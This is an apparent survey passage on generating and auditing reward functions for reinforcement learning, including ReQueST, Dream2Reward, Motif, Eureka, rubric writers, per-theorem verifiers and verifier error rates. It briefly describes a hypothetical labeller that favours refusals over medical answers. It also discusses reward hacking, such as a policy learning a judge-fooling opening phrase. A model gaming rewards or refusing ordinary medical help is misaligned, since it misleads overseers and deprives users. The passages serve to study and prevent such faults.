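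Exact matching often has the same fault. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) describes an audit of 226,000 responses that rule-based checkers had rejected, and 38.5% of them were correct. When VeriFree matches an exact checker, it has the same false negatives. A judge that compares meanings can avoid them but may accept wrong answers.

For short answers, using only one correct form as the reference seems to do little harm. When Zhou and colleagues added other correct forms of each answer to a set of maths problems, results improved only slightly. Training probably helps, since each update also teaches the policy to write answers in the reference's form.

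RLPR's average reduces the penalty for a synonym, because one unlikely token no longer makes the whole score low. To test this reward, people marked sampled responses to 50 general questions and 50 maths questions as right or wrong. On the general questions, a correct response outscored an incorrect one 61% of the time with a rule-based checker and 69% with a trained verifier, counting ties as half. RLPR's reward did at least 20% better than the verifier. But an equally good answer can differ from a paragraph-long reference in its order, emphasis and choice of examples, and averaging over tokens doesn't correct for that.

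### Resemblance and quality

A likelihood measures how closely something resembles the model's training data. It also measures quality only if that data comes from experts who choose answers with probability proportional to $e^{r/\alpha}$, where $r$ is the answer's true quality, as the endogenous reward assumes. With $\alpha = 1$, an answer one point better would have to be 2.7 times as common. Videos of skilled players may come close to this, but text from the web doesn't, because people also repeat things that are short, familiar or wrong.

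Length alone can decide the ranking, because every token that isn't certain lowers the log-likelihood. If each token has a probability of 0.8, a 100-token answer scores −22 and a 200-token answer scores −45. Raw likelihood therefore tends to favour short answers, whereas judges often favour long ones. "Ibuprofen is fine for a headache" is short, fluent and similar to sentences many people write, so it could easily outscore a careful warning about warfarin. Probability is also split among different wordings of the same answer. If ten wordings of the warning are equally common, each gets only a tenth of the warning's total probability, while the probability of a stock phrase isn't divided this way.

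A likelihood also covers every detail of the data, including those that don't matter for the task. In the expert videos of the game Pong, the opponent never scored. Once the opponent scored a point against a policy in training, every later frame showed a score that wasn't in the video model's training data, and the policy became erratic. Hiding the scoreboard made its play more stable. A policy that found a better strategy than the experts' could have the same problem, because its frames would also differ from the training data.

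Comparing two probabilities removes some of these effects. DPO's ratio cancels whatever makes an answer likely under both models, such as common phrases, and RLPR's subtraction corrects for how easy the reference is to guess. Both rewards still depend on wording. Likelihood rewards are therefore safest where the data contain only good behaviour, or where a short reference answer has essentially one correct form.

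## Can a reward function be learned from what a model generates?

A developer can also build a separate reward function from the behaviour, labels or scoring rules that a generative model produces. Much of this material exists before the policy starts training, so people can check it for mistakes first. How many mistakes they can find depends on the material. For example, a person can see a car leave the road in a video clip, but not in the thousands of numbers a video model uses to represent that clip.

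### Asking about behaviour that never happened

If a robot never goes near the stairs in training, its reward model has no example of a fall. Sending the robot down the stairs would provide one, but at the cost of a robot. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, had a generative model imagine such cases instead. Their method, ReQueST, works as follows:

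1. The developer records random behaviour in the environment and trains a generative model on it. The model learns which starting situations are likely and what each action leads to.
2. An optimiser searches for an imagined sequence of behaviour, called a trajectory, that would make a useful question.
3. The user labels each step of the trajectory as good, neutral or unsafe.
4. A group of neural networks (four in the experiments) learns to predict the labels.
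5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the user is satisfied. Only then does an agent act in the real environment, choosing actions that the learned reward favours.

The networks' average prediction gives the reward for a step:

$$r = \sum_{c} p(c)\, R_c$$

Here $p(c)$ is the average probability of label $c$, and $R_c$ is a fixed reward for that label. In the paper's navigation task, the rewards were 1 for good, 0 for neutral and −10 for unsafe. A step that is 60% likely to be good, 30% neutral and 10% unsafe gets a reward of 0.6 − 1.0 = −0.4, because the small chance of danger outweighs the probable benefit.

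To choose a question, the optimiser looks for the trajectory $\tau$ that maximises

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \ln p(\tau)$$

The first term measures how useful the question is. The second is the trajectory's log-probability under the generative model, which keeps it realistic. Each round uses four versions of $J$ and asks one question for each:

- Uncertain behaviour, on which the networks disagree. If two networks give "good" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, with the rest on "neutral", their disagreement is 0.37 on the paper's measure. If both say 0.5, it is 0, because they agree that the case is ambiguous.
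- Behaviour with a high predicted reward.
- Behaviour with a low predicted reward. This adds unsafe examples, which are rare in ordinary data.
- Novel behaviour, unlike anything the user has labelled. This helps most early on, when the networks' disagreement is a poor guide to what they don't know.

The weight $\lambda$ matters because an unrestricted search can produce images that no user can interpret, while a very cautious one produces only queries about ordinary behaviour. The best value varied by task. A car-racing game needed realistic sequences, but the navigation task needed the realism term switched off.

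### Finding reward hacking in advance

The high-reward questions are the most interesting of the four because they let a person correct mistakes in the reward model before any policy can exploit them. Policy training searches for behaviour that the reward model rates highly. ReQueST runs the same search over imagined behaviour and shows the result to a person. If the top-rated behaviour turns out to be useless, the person's label corrects the reward model.

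In the navigation task, for example, the agent started in the lower left corner of a square, and the first demonstrations showed it moving up and to the right into a goal region. The reward model then predicted even higher reward further up and to the right, so the first high-reward questions were about the far corner, well past the goal. After the simulated user labelled them neutral, the high-reward questions shifted to the goal region.

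However, when Reddy and colleagues removed the high-reward questions from this task, the reward model became no less accurate. Accuracy fell only when they removed the uncertain questions. In a world with two coordinates, uncertain questions may be enough to find the mistakes that high-reward questions would find. The argument for high-reward questions is still good, but this experiment doesn't show that they are necessary.

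ReQueST's main results also come from this task. Its reward model identified 100% of unsafe states, and its agent never entered the trap in the upper right. The baselines, for which users labelled only behaviour from the training environment, identified none, and their agents failed 75% of the time. But the test was designed to suit ReQueST. Agents were trained far from the trap, then tested from a starting point next to it. ReQueST could present any position directly for users to label, using rules of motion that the researchers had written by hand. The users in every experiment were programs that knew the right answers. When the starting conditions were the same in training and testing, ReQueST did no better than the baselines on the two tasks compared, and sometimes did worse.

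The car-racing result is better evidence because the starting conditions were the same in training and testing, and the video model had learned from data. ReQueST still outperformed the baselines, mainly because their queries were repetitive and rarely showed the car leaving the road.

### ReQueST with real people

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) replaced the simulated users with paid contractors. The agent had to collect three apples in a 3D arena without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena to provide data for the video model. Labelling took only another 10 hours. For each short clip, a contractor drew a curve showing how good the situation was at each moment, on a scale from −1 to 1. The first 500 clips showed random actions, and the next 200 showed behaviour with very high or very low predicted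 reward.

The agent ate two of the three apples on average. The whole process involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than ordinary reinforcement learning, depending on the size of the arena, and most of the falls in this process happened while the contractors were exploring.

The human feedback had a flaw that more questions wouldn't have fixed. The instructions told contractors to rate each moment by the distance to the nearest visible apple, so the best policy would have been to walk up to an apple and stand there. The researchers noticed this and added a rule by hand that gave a bonus of 100 when the predicted reward reached 0.7 and then dropped to 0.1 or less within 15 steps, which normally meant that the agent had eaten the apple.

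Errors can also come from the video model. If it wrongly shows a dangerous action ending well, the user will label that action as good. *Robotic Video World Models* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports that video models break physical laws even at large scale, and that developers add recordings of failures to the training data because the models otherwise tend to predict success. That tendency is a particular problem for ReQueST, which needs to show users failures. Rahtz and colleagues found that removing recordings of falls from the training data made no significant difference to the agent's safety. But their contractors gave low ratings to being near the edge, so the agent could learn to stay away without seeing a fall.

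ReQueST's great strength is that the user can inspect every clip, but the user sees only the clips that the search produces. *Safe Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Justifications* points out that generating informative clips takes a lot of computation in complex environments, and that the agent may still reach unsafe states once deployed. Some behaviour is also too complicated to judge from a clip. Reddy and colleagues give the example of managing a public transit system.

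### Comparing real behaviour with generated video

Newer methods work without the user and compare the robot's behaviour directly with what a video model generates. The likelihood rewards in the previous section instead measure how well the model predicts the policy's own frames.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Goal-Driven Reward by Video Diffusion Models for Reinforcement Learning*, call their method GenReward. A video model receives a starting image and an instruction such as "pick up the blue fork", and generates a video of the task being done. GenReward takes two rewards from this video. Every 128 steps, it encodes the robot's recent frames and the generated video as lists of numbers and measures their similarity. It also picks the generated frame that best matches the instruction, and estimates how likely the robot's current action is to lead there. The total is

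$$r = 0.01\, r_{\text{video}} + 0.00001\, r_{\text{frame}} + r_{\text{env}}$$

where $r_{\text{env}}$ is the task's own reward. GenReward therefore supplements an existing reward instead of replacing it. On a simulated shelf-placing task, the return rose from 154 with the task's reward alone to 814. On a simulated walking task, generated videos worked about as well as real ones (782 against 784).

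Wang and colleagues also trained a policy with faulty videos, in which objects jumped from place to place. On a pick-and-place task, the return was 454 with the task's reward alone, 574 with the faulty videos and 796 with normal ones, so the faults removed about two-thirds of the videos' benefit. The damage might have been worse if the policy hadn't also been trained on the task's own reward.

The choice of goal frame can also cause errors. For a video of a robot picking up an apple, the program chose a frame in which the gripper didn't fully hold the apple, although the next-ranked frame showed a successful grasp. A developer could catch this mistake by looking at one picture per task.

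### Comparing changes

A robot can look close to success while doing the wrong thing, such as stalling with its gripper beside a cup. *Dream2Reward* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares changes in the scene instead of whole scenes. Its model learns from videos of successful robot and human manipulation. Given the instruction and the last four frames, it predicts an encoded image of how the scene should look half a second later. Subtracting the current encoding gives the change that success would require. The reward compares this with the actual change.

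Let $a$ be the cosine of the angle between the two changes, which is 1 for the same direction and −1 for opposite directions. Let $m$ be the size of the smaller change divided by the size of the larger. With the paper's settings, the reward is

$$r = a\,m - 0.3\,(1 - m)$$

cut off at −1 and 1. Some examples:

| What happened | $a$ | $m$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The predicted change | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
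| Right direction, half the size | 1 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Right direction, twice the size | 1 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Almost no change | any | near 0 | about −0.30 |
| Opposite direction, right size | −1 | 1 | −1.00 |

On 400 recordings of real robots, a successful attempt outscored a failed one about 95% of the time. The figure was 93% for ROBOMETER and 41% for Robo-Dopamine, two reward models that estimate progress towards completing a task. When the researchers kept the trained video model but rewarded how well it explained the observed frames, the figure fell to 46%, slightly worse than chance, so the high accuracy came from comparing changes.

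The 95% is hard to interpret, however, because 200 of the 234 recorded successes were human demonstrations, while all 166 failures came from a trained policy. A reward model could score well by telling human-controlled movements from a policy's, without recognising success.

The training results are more convincing. In simulation, a policy trained with Dream2Reward closed a drawer and a microwave almost every time, while one trained with Robo-Dopamine learned neither task. On the microwave task, the 20% of training checkpoints with the highest Robo-Dopamine scores succeeded only 0.5% of the time.

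On four tasks with a real robot, the researchers used each reward model to label recorded attempts and steered an existing policy with those labels. Success rose from 17% without steering to 34.5% with Dream2Reward and 28% with ROBOMETER. With 200 attempts each, the improvement over the unsteered policy is clear, but Dream2Reward's lead over ROBOMETER could be due to chance.

Dream2Reward makes one fixed prediction for each situation. If a robot can go around an obstacle on either side, the model may predict the left side and penalise a good move to the right. A developer would struggle to notice this in advance, because each prediction is an encoding of about 262,000 numbers, and the model makes a new one at every step.

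### Labels from a language model

In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, which trains a reward model on the choices a language model makes between answers using written principles. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes this as applying the same principles to every prompt, which assumes that they suit every prompt.

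Suppose one principle favours the less harmful answer, and a user asks about warfarin and ibuprofen. One answer explains the bleeding risk and the other declines to discuss medicines. The labelling model might choose the refusal because it contains no medical advice that could be wrong. If it does this consistently, thousands of labels will train the reward model to score refusals higher.

Anyone can read the principles, and a doctor could check a sample of the labels and find this pattern. Errors are harder to find once a reward model has been trained on the labels, because it outputs only a score.

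*Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) used the same construction for NetHack, a computer game in which a player explores a dungeon and fights monsters. The game shows a short text message on 10% to 20% of screens, for example when the player kills something or is starving. Llama 2, a language model with 70 billion parameters, read pairs of these messages and chose the more promising one, or neither. A small network then learned from these choices to score messages, so the policy could train without running the language model.

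The network uses the Bradley–Terry loss, with an addition for pairs where the language model chose neither:

$$L_{\text{neither}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\ln P(a \succ b) + \ln P(b \succ a)\right]$$

The loss for an undecided label is 0.69 when the two scores are equal and 1.13 when they differ by 2, so training on such a label pulls the scores together. Letting the model abstain reduces the number of arbitrary labels.

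A policy could still collect reward by triggering the same good message repeatedly. The reward during play is therefore

$$r = \frac{r_\phi}{N^\beta} \quad \text{if } r_\phi \ge \epsilon, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

where $r_\phi$ is the network's score and $N$ counts how often the message has appeared in the current game. With $\beta = 1$, a message that has appeared five times earns a fifth of its score. The threshold $\epsilon$ removes low scores, which are mostly noise from imperfect labels.

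A policy trained only on this reward achieved a higher game score than one trained on the game score. The score-trained policy rushed down into the dungeon, where the monsters are more dangerous, while Motif's policy fought more, gained experience and survived longer. Training on both rewards gave the best results. The combination succeeded about 30% of the time at a very hard task, finding a character called the Oracle, on which no earlier method had made meaningful progress without human demonstrations.

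Klissarov and colleagues found that combining a sensible learned reward with a task reward can produce a policy that doesn't do the task as intended. They call this misalignment by composition. Checking the labels alone wouldn't reveal it.

The language model receives only the game's messages, so it can't judge anything that isn't described in them. But the reward is unusually easy to inspect. Before the adjustment for repeats, it depends only on one short message, so a developer could read through a list of every message in the data with its score.

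### Reward functions written as code

A language model can also write the reward function as a program. The best-known example is Eureka (Ma and colleagues, 2024). According to *Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey of robot learning, Eureka gives a language model the source code of a simulated environment and a description of the task. The model writes several candidate reward functions, and reinforcement learning trains a policy with each. The model then reads a summary of the training statistics and writes improved versions. Eureka's rewards outperformed those of human experts on 83% of 29 tasks.

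Suppose the task is to open a drawer, and the program gives one point for every centimetre the drawer moves outwards. Opening a 30-centimetre drawer once earns 30 points, but opening and closing it ten times earns 300, because the program does not subtract points for closing. The summary would show the points rising while the success rate stayed low, and the model could fix the program in the next round.

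This correction depends on having a success rate. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) notes that the original Eureka experiments used fitness functions that already existed for each task. The 83% result shows that a language model can turn a known measure of success into a reward that is easier to learn from, but not that the model can decide what success means.

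The search also takes a lot of compute. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) points out that every round requires full training runs, each with thousands of updates. Eureka's default is 16 candidates per round, according to *RF-Agent* (2026), so five rounds would mean training 80 policies. *Agentic Robot Creation* ran a much smaller search, with two rounds of two candidates. GPT-6 Astra compared the results and decided what to change, without a fixed selection rule.

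*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reviews several attempts to improve the search. One system, R\*, copies parts of one reward function into another without calling the language model. It also has the model write critic programs that compare stretches of behaviour, then adjusts the numbers in each reward function to fit those comparisons. Another method starts each new policy partway from the previous best one to save training time. A method for a racing game uses no fitness function during the search and trains only the candidates that best agree with earlier preferences. Not needing a fitness function makes the approach usable for more tasks, but errors in the preferences then affect which reward functions are kept.

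Code is the most readable form of reward. *EvoNav* (2026), which evolves reward functions for robot navigation, uses Python partly because it makes each component of the reward explicit. An engineer can see that the drawer program never subtracts points, but will find it harder to notice when a program leaves out something important, such as how hard the robot pulls.

### Rubrics written by a model

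Code can measure a drawer's position, but not whether medical advice is clear. For tasks that code can't score, a language model can write a rubric that a judge then applies. Judges such as RM-R1 write a rubric during each judgement. If a model instead writes a rubric for each prompt before training, people can correct the rubrics before training starts.

Shan and Shao list several ways to generate rubrics. The model may write a checklist from the prompt alone, or use a contrastive method, such as comparing a good reply with a poor one. For the warfarin question, it might then write "mentions the risk of bleeding", because only the good reply does. But if only the good reply uses headings, "uses headings" separates the two just as well.

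A developer can also train the rubric writer. In EvoLM, a judge that doesn't change during training uses the new rubric to score a preferred answer and a rejected one, and the gap between the scores measures how useful the rubric is. Scores of 7 and 4 give a gap of 3, while scores of 6 and 6 mean the rubric is useless. This method has the same weakness as training a judge on verdicts alone, since a rubric about headings can produce a large gap even if headings aren't why the answer was preferred.

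EvoLM and similar systems keep updating their rubrics as the policy changes. This helps because a policy can learn to exploit gaps in a fixed rubric, and an update can add criteria for new kinds of mistake. But Shan and Shao warn of feedback loops between the policy and the rubrics, and of criteria that gradually drift. Updating also makes inspection harder, because a rubric that an expert approved last week may no longer be in use.

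An error can come from the rubric or from the judge that applies it. A physician can check one ten-line rubric in a minute, but checking ten thousand would take about a month of full-time work, so in practice experts can only check a sample.

### A verifier for every theorem

In mathematics, a language model can sometimes write a program that checks whether an answer is right. Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, used such programs to train a model to disprove false claims. They took true theorems and removed one condition from each. For example, the theorem "every prime number greater than 2 is odd" becomes false without "greater than 2", and 2 is a counterexample. A verifier for this false claim would check that the proposed number is prime and not odd.

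The researchers started with 6,748 theorems and produced 18,262 altered claims. A teacher model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had to decide whether each claim made sense, write a verifier in Python, and propose a counterexample that passed it. If the code failed, the teacher was given the error and could try again up to five times. It produced verifiers for 12,376 claims, and filtering left 4,707.

Testing the verifier on the teacher's own counterexample catches broken code. It won't catch a misunderstanding of the theorem, because the teacher may build the same mistake into both. The researchers therefore had a person check the results. One of the paper's authors reviewed 177 answers from trained models without relying on the verifiers' decisions:

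| Verifier's decision | Answers checked | Decision upheld | Decision overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 101 | 99 | 2 |
| Rejected | 76 | 74 | 2 |

Of the two wrongly accepted answers, one met the conditions but didn't contradict the claim, and the other was badly constructed. One correct answer was rejected because the instructions had described the wrong answer format. The other was rejected even though the altered claim was still true and the model had correctly said that no counterexample existed.

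The overall accuracy of 97.7% is impressive for code that no person wrote. According to the paper, none of the four errors came from a faulty verifier, but accepting an answer that doesn't contradict the claim looks like a verifier fault. With only 101 accepted answers, the true share of bad ones could be as high as 7%. There was also only one reviewer.

A bigger limitation is that the answers all concerned test claims from a stricter set, for which the teacher's counterexample had passed the verifier. Of the 3,506 claims used in reinforcement learning, 2,318 had no such confirmed counterexample. Some of these may be true, in which case the verifier would reject the right response. The audit doesn't measure how often this happens.

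The audit covered only the verifiers' decisions. Zouak and colleagues gave up on checking the code because many verifiers use shortcuts that are incomplete in theory but work on the answers models give. They argue that where a program can settle the question, a written verifier is still better than a language-model judge, because its errors are fixed and people can audit them once. Fixed errors are easier to find, but they also give the policy the same undeserved reward every time, and later training may produce answers that the shortcuts can't handle.

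Even a correct verifier needs a good formula to turn its checks into a reward. Zouak and colleagues tried two. One gave partial credit for meeting the remaining conditions and penalised giving up. The other depended only on whether the answer contradicted the claim, with a penalty for answers the program couldn't read. For the claim that every prime is odd, the rewards would be:

| Answer | Partial credit | Outcome only |
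|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1.00 | 1 |
| 4 (even, but not prime) | 0.75 | 1 |
| 3 (prime, but odd) | 0.35 | 0 |
| "None" (gives up) | −0.20 | 0 |

The outcome-only formula gives the answer 4 full marks, although 4 isn't a counterexample. In one test, answers from the policy trained with this formula contradicted the claim in 59% of cases but were fully valid in only 50%. So about one in six of the answers that would have earned full marks was wrong, even though the verifier's individual checks worked as intended.

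Both formulas raised the share of false claims that the model could disprove from 30% to about 50%, but they had very different effects on true theorems, for which the right response is to say that no counterexample exists. Averaged over four training runs, the model did this for 66% of true theorems with the outcome-only formula and 33% with partial credit. Under partial credit, a wrong guess always earns more than giving up, so the model learned to guess. The difference mostly disappeared when the researchers asked directly whether each theorem was true or false. The outcome-only model also gave up on 10% of false claims, compared with 2% for the partial-credit model. Both models trained with the same verifiers, so an audit of the verifiers alone couldn't have predicted these differences.

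## How is a reward model checked before it is used for training?

A developer can compare a reward model's choices with known correct answers, count its mistakes, compare it with another reward function, or watch the behaviour it produces. Each test misses faults that another would find. All four check verdicts and scores, whereas meta-verification, described earlier, checks a judge's reasons.

### Preference benchmarks

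A preference benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with answers of known relative quality. The reward model scores the answers, and its accuracy is how often it gives the best one the highest score. The widely used RewardBench has two answers per prompt, so guessing scores 50%. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses four answers for most prompts, only one of them right, which lowers the guessing score to 25%. About 70% of the prompts are previously unused questions from real chatbot users, so a reward model is less likely to have trained on them. Leading models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench.

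The table shows where the labels come from, with scores for the top scalar model in the 2025 results and for a language-model judge.

| Domain | Prompts | How the benchmark decides which answer is right | Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B, scalar) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models must agree | 84.6 | 75.5 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | A program checks a rule, such as avoiding the letter "u" | 66.3 | 61.9 |
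| Maths | 183 | Majority vote, then a manual check | 77.6 | 89.8 |
| Safety | 450 | Rubrics, then a manual check | 96.7 | 88.1 |
| Focus | 495 | Wrong answers respond to an altered prompt | 98.4 | 80.5 |
| Ties | 102 | Manual check | 81.2 | 81.1 |
| Average | | | 84.1 | 79.5 |

The scalar model scores higher on average, but the judge scores 12 points higher on maths, so a developer training a maths policy should go by the maths score rather than the average.

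The Ties domain tests reward models on questions with several equally good answers, such as "Name a colour of the rainbow". A good reward model should score all seven colours about equally. The benchmark checks that every right answer scores higher than every wrong one, and that the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. Suppose "red" scores 8, "green" 3 and "pink" 1. Both right answers outscore the wrong one, which is all that ordinary accuracy measures, but the gap of 2 is smaller than the spread of 5. Training on these scores would mostly teach the policy to say "red".

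Benchmark labels can also be wrong. If both of the models that label the factuality answers make the same error, a reward model that judges the answer correctly loses a point. Published scores aren't always comparable, because papers may use different parts of a benchmark. For example, *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out the Ties subset because its judges pick a single best answer, and sets aside 500 of the other prompts for development.

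Newer benchmarks cover longer and more specialised work. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses research reports written by AI agents, mostly 1,000 to 5,000 tokens long. Language models scored the reports using rubrics from two existing benchmarks. The researchers then grouped reports on the same question into 160 pairs, 138 sets of three and 33 sets of four. They kept only groups whose reports had similar scores and were within 10% of each other in length. Human reviewers removed cases where they completely disagreed with the models' order.

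The table compares three of the reward models that appear in the results of both benchmarks:

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Reports: better of two | Reports: best of three | Reports: full order of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B, scalar) | 84.1 | 68.1 | 66.7 | 47.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-RM-RB2 (scalar) | 76.1 | 66.3 | 69.6 | 53.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (judge) | 77.7 | 81.9 | 91.3 | 70.3 |
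| Guessing | about 25 | 50 | 33 | 17 |

The model that scores best on short answers scores far below the judge on reports, so a benchmark score on one kind of text is weak evidence of how well a model judges another. The size of the judge's lead is uncertain, because Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied many of the labels and may share the preferences of the judge, a smaller Gemini model. Because the compared reports are matched for length, the test could also miss a judge's strong preference for long reports. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well do better.

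Benchmark answers also come from other models, not from the policy in training, so whether the scores predict training results is a separate question.

### Why raw agreement misleads

Another check is to count how often a judge agrees with people. This number depends heavily on how many of the answers are good. Suppose physicians accept 90 of 100 replies to medical questions. A judge that accepts everything agrees with them 90% of the time. A second judge that accepts 81 of the 90 good replies and rejects 9 of the 10 bad ones also agrees 90% of the time. The first judge is useless for training because it gives every reply the same reward.

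Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the judge and the physicians each accepted replies at random, at their own overall acceptance rates. Kappa is 0 for the first judge and 0.59 for the second, whose $p_e$ is 0.756.

Kappa still depends on the mix of good and bad answers. If half the answers were good and the second judge made errors at the same rates, its kappa would be 0.80. Balanced accuracy avoids this by averaging the share of good answers accepted and the share of bad answers rejected. It is 50% for the first judge and 90% for the second, whatever the mix. Gupta and Joshi report that 18 judges had balanced accuracies from 56% to 85% on the harder half of a set of disputed rubric criteria.

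Human grading is expensive, so developers often compare a judge with a panel of stronger models instead. Gupta and Joshi describe one such test, in which a weak judge wrongly credited 10.3% of unmet medical criteria and missed 6.8% of met ones. On science rubrics the figures were 19.8% and 4.4%. But panel members tend to make the same mistakes. A study of nine leading judges found that together they were worth only about two independent votes. By a standard formula, $n$ judges are worth $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$ independent votes if the errors of every pair have correlation $\rho$, so nine judges are worth two when $\rho$ is about 0.44. A judge that shares the panel's mistakes will also look more accurate than it is.

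### How errors shrink the learning signal

A verifier that gives a reward of 1 or 0 can make two kinds of error that affect training. Its false-positive rate $\rho^+$ is the share of bad answers that it accepts, and its false-negative rate $\rho^-$ is the share of good answers that it rejects.

Let $p$ be the share of the policy's answers to a prompt that are good. On average, a good answer earns $1-\rho^-$ and a bad one earns $\rho^+$. The average reward over all answers is

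$$\mu = p(1-\rho^-) + (1-p)\rho^+ = \rho^+ + Jp, \qquad J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

Subtracting this average gives the expected advantages:

$$\text{good: } (1-\rho^-) - \mu = J(1-p), \qquad \text{bad: } \rho^+ - \mu = -Jp$$

With a perfect verifier, the advantages would be $1-p$ and $-p$. Random errors therefore multiply the learning signal by $J$, known as Youden's index. $J$ is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that accepts good and bad answers equally often.

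Gupta and Joshi report error rates that Cai and colleagues measured on MATH-500, a set of maths problems. A language-model verifier had a false positive rate of 33.6% and a false negative rate of 16.2%, so $J = 1 - 0.336 - 0.162 = 0.502$. A rule-based checker had no false positives and a false negative rate of 10.4%, so $J = 0.896$. If half the answers are good, a good answer's advantage is 0.5 with a perfect verifier, 0.448 with the rule-based checker and 0.251 with the language model.

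GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which the errors change. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that the expected gap between the advantages of good and bad answers is then

$$\frac{J}{\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}}$$

For the two verifiers above, this gives the following gaps in large groups:

| Share of answers that are good | Perfect verifier | Rule checker | Language model |
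|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 8 | 3.02 | 2.84 | 1.03 |
| 1 in 2 | 2.00 | 1.80 | 1.02 |
| 7 in 8 | 3.02 | 2.18 | 1.20 |

On hard problems, the language model's signal falls to about a third of the perfect signal, while the rule checker's hardly falls. When only one answer in eight is correct, nearly three-quarters of the answers the language model accepts are wrong. This may explain why false positives do more harm than false negatives at the same $J$. In experiments by Rad and colleagues with a small model learning to write Python, accuracy at $J = 0.3$ reached 16.0% when false negatives dominated and 14.6% when false positives did, compared with 20.8% without errors.

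According to the formula, training improves the policy when $J$ is positive and makes it worse when $J$ is negative. The same experiments showed both effects.

Rad and colleagues also predict that when $J$ is positive, errors slow learning without lowering the final accuracy. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove that errors do lower final accuracy under a KL penalty, because a weaker signal can't move the policy as far from the reference model. In their formula, a policy that starts at 30% accuracy with a penalty weight of 1 ends near 100% with a perfect verifier, 74% with the rule checker and 55% with the language model. With a weight of 0.1, all three end near 100%, so by this theory the lost accuracy matters only when the penalty is strong. But in practice, *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* found an accuracy gap that persisted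 when small models got much more compute.

### When the error rates mislead

The derivation assumes that errors don't depend on an answer's content, so all bad answers are equally likely to be accepted and all good answers are equally likely to be rejected. Real errors often depend on the prompt or the wording.

About 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a set of programming problems, are wrong. In maths, a wrong reference makes a verifier reject the right answer and accept one particular wrong answer, so $J$ is negative for that prompt even if it is high on average. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied programming tests that let some bad code through. The average $J$ was positive and performance on new problems barely dropped, but nearly half of the reward given in error went to code with real bugs, concentrated on certain tasks. A developer should therefore break down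 error rates by type of task.

Errors that depend on wording are more dangerous. Suppose a judge accepts any answer that begins with a certain phrase, and 1% of bad answers begin that way. Before training, the phrase adds at most one percentage point to the false-positive rate. But the policy can learn to begin every answer with it, and $J$ can then fall to zero or below.

The estimate also needs enough graded answers. With 200 good and 200 bad answers, the language-model verifier's $J$ of 0.50 would have a 95% margin of error of about 0.08. If 90% of the policy's answers are good, finding 200 bad ones requires grading about 2,000 answers.

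### Comparing reward functions without training

Two reward functions can assign very different rewards at each step and still rank policies in the same order, so comparing their values directly can be misleading.

Suppose a robot can move between a hall and a kitchen, and its owner wants it in the kitchen. The table gives three possible rewards for each move. It also gives the returns, using a discount factor of 0.9, for three policies that start in the hall.

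| | Intended reward | Shaped reward | Entry reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the hall | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hall to kitchen | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Kitchen to hall | 0 | −10 | 0 |
| Stay in the kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| *Return: always stay in the hall* | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *Return: enter the kitchen and stay* | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| *Return: keep going back and forth* | 5.3 | 5.3 | 52.6 |

The shaped reward is very different from the intended reward but gives the same returns. Changing only one number in the shaped reward produces the entry reward, which makes going back and forth the best policy.

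The shaped reward comes from potential shaping, which gives each situation $s$ a potential $\Phi(s)$, here 0 for the hall and 10 for the kitchen. Potential shaping then adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Over a whole episode the intermediate potentials cancel, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance called EPIC that ignores shaping. It first converts each reward to a standard form, a step known as canonicalisation:

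$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') - m(s) + \gamma\, m(s') - \gamma\, \bar m$$

Here $m(s)$ is the average reward for taking a random action in $s$ and ending up in a random situation, and $\bar m$ is the average of $m(s)$ over random situations. The added terms remove whatever depends only on the potentials. In the example, the intended and shaped rewards both become −0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and 0.5 for the four moves. The entry reward becomes −2.75, 2.75, 2.25 and −2.25.

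EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two standard forms over a chosen set of moves:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The EPIC distance is 0 for a perfect correlation and 1 for a perfect negative one. The shaped reward is at distance 0 from the intended reward. The entry reward's correlation with the intended reward is only 0.10, which gives a distance of 0.67, so EPIC detects the fault without training a policy.

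Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance between two rewards limits how much return a policy can lose by optimising one instead of the other. The limit can be very loose. For the entry reward it is more than 300, although the robot can earn at most 10 under the intended reward.

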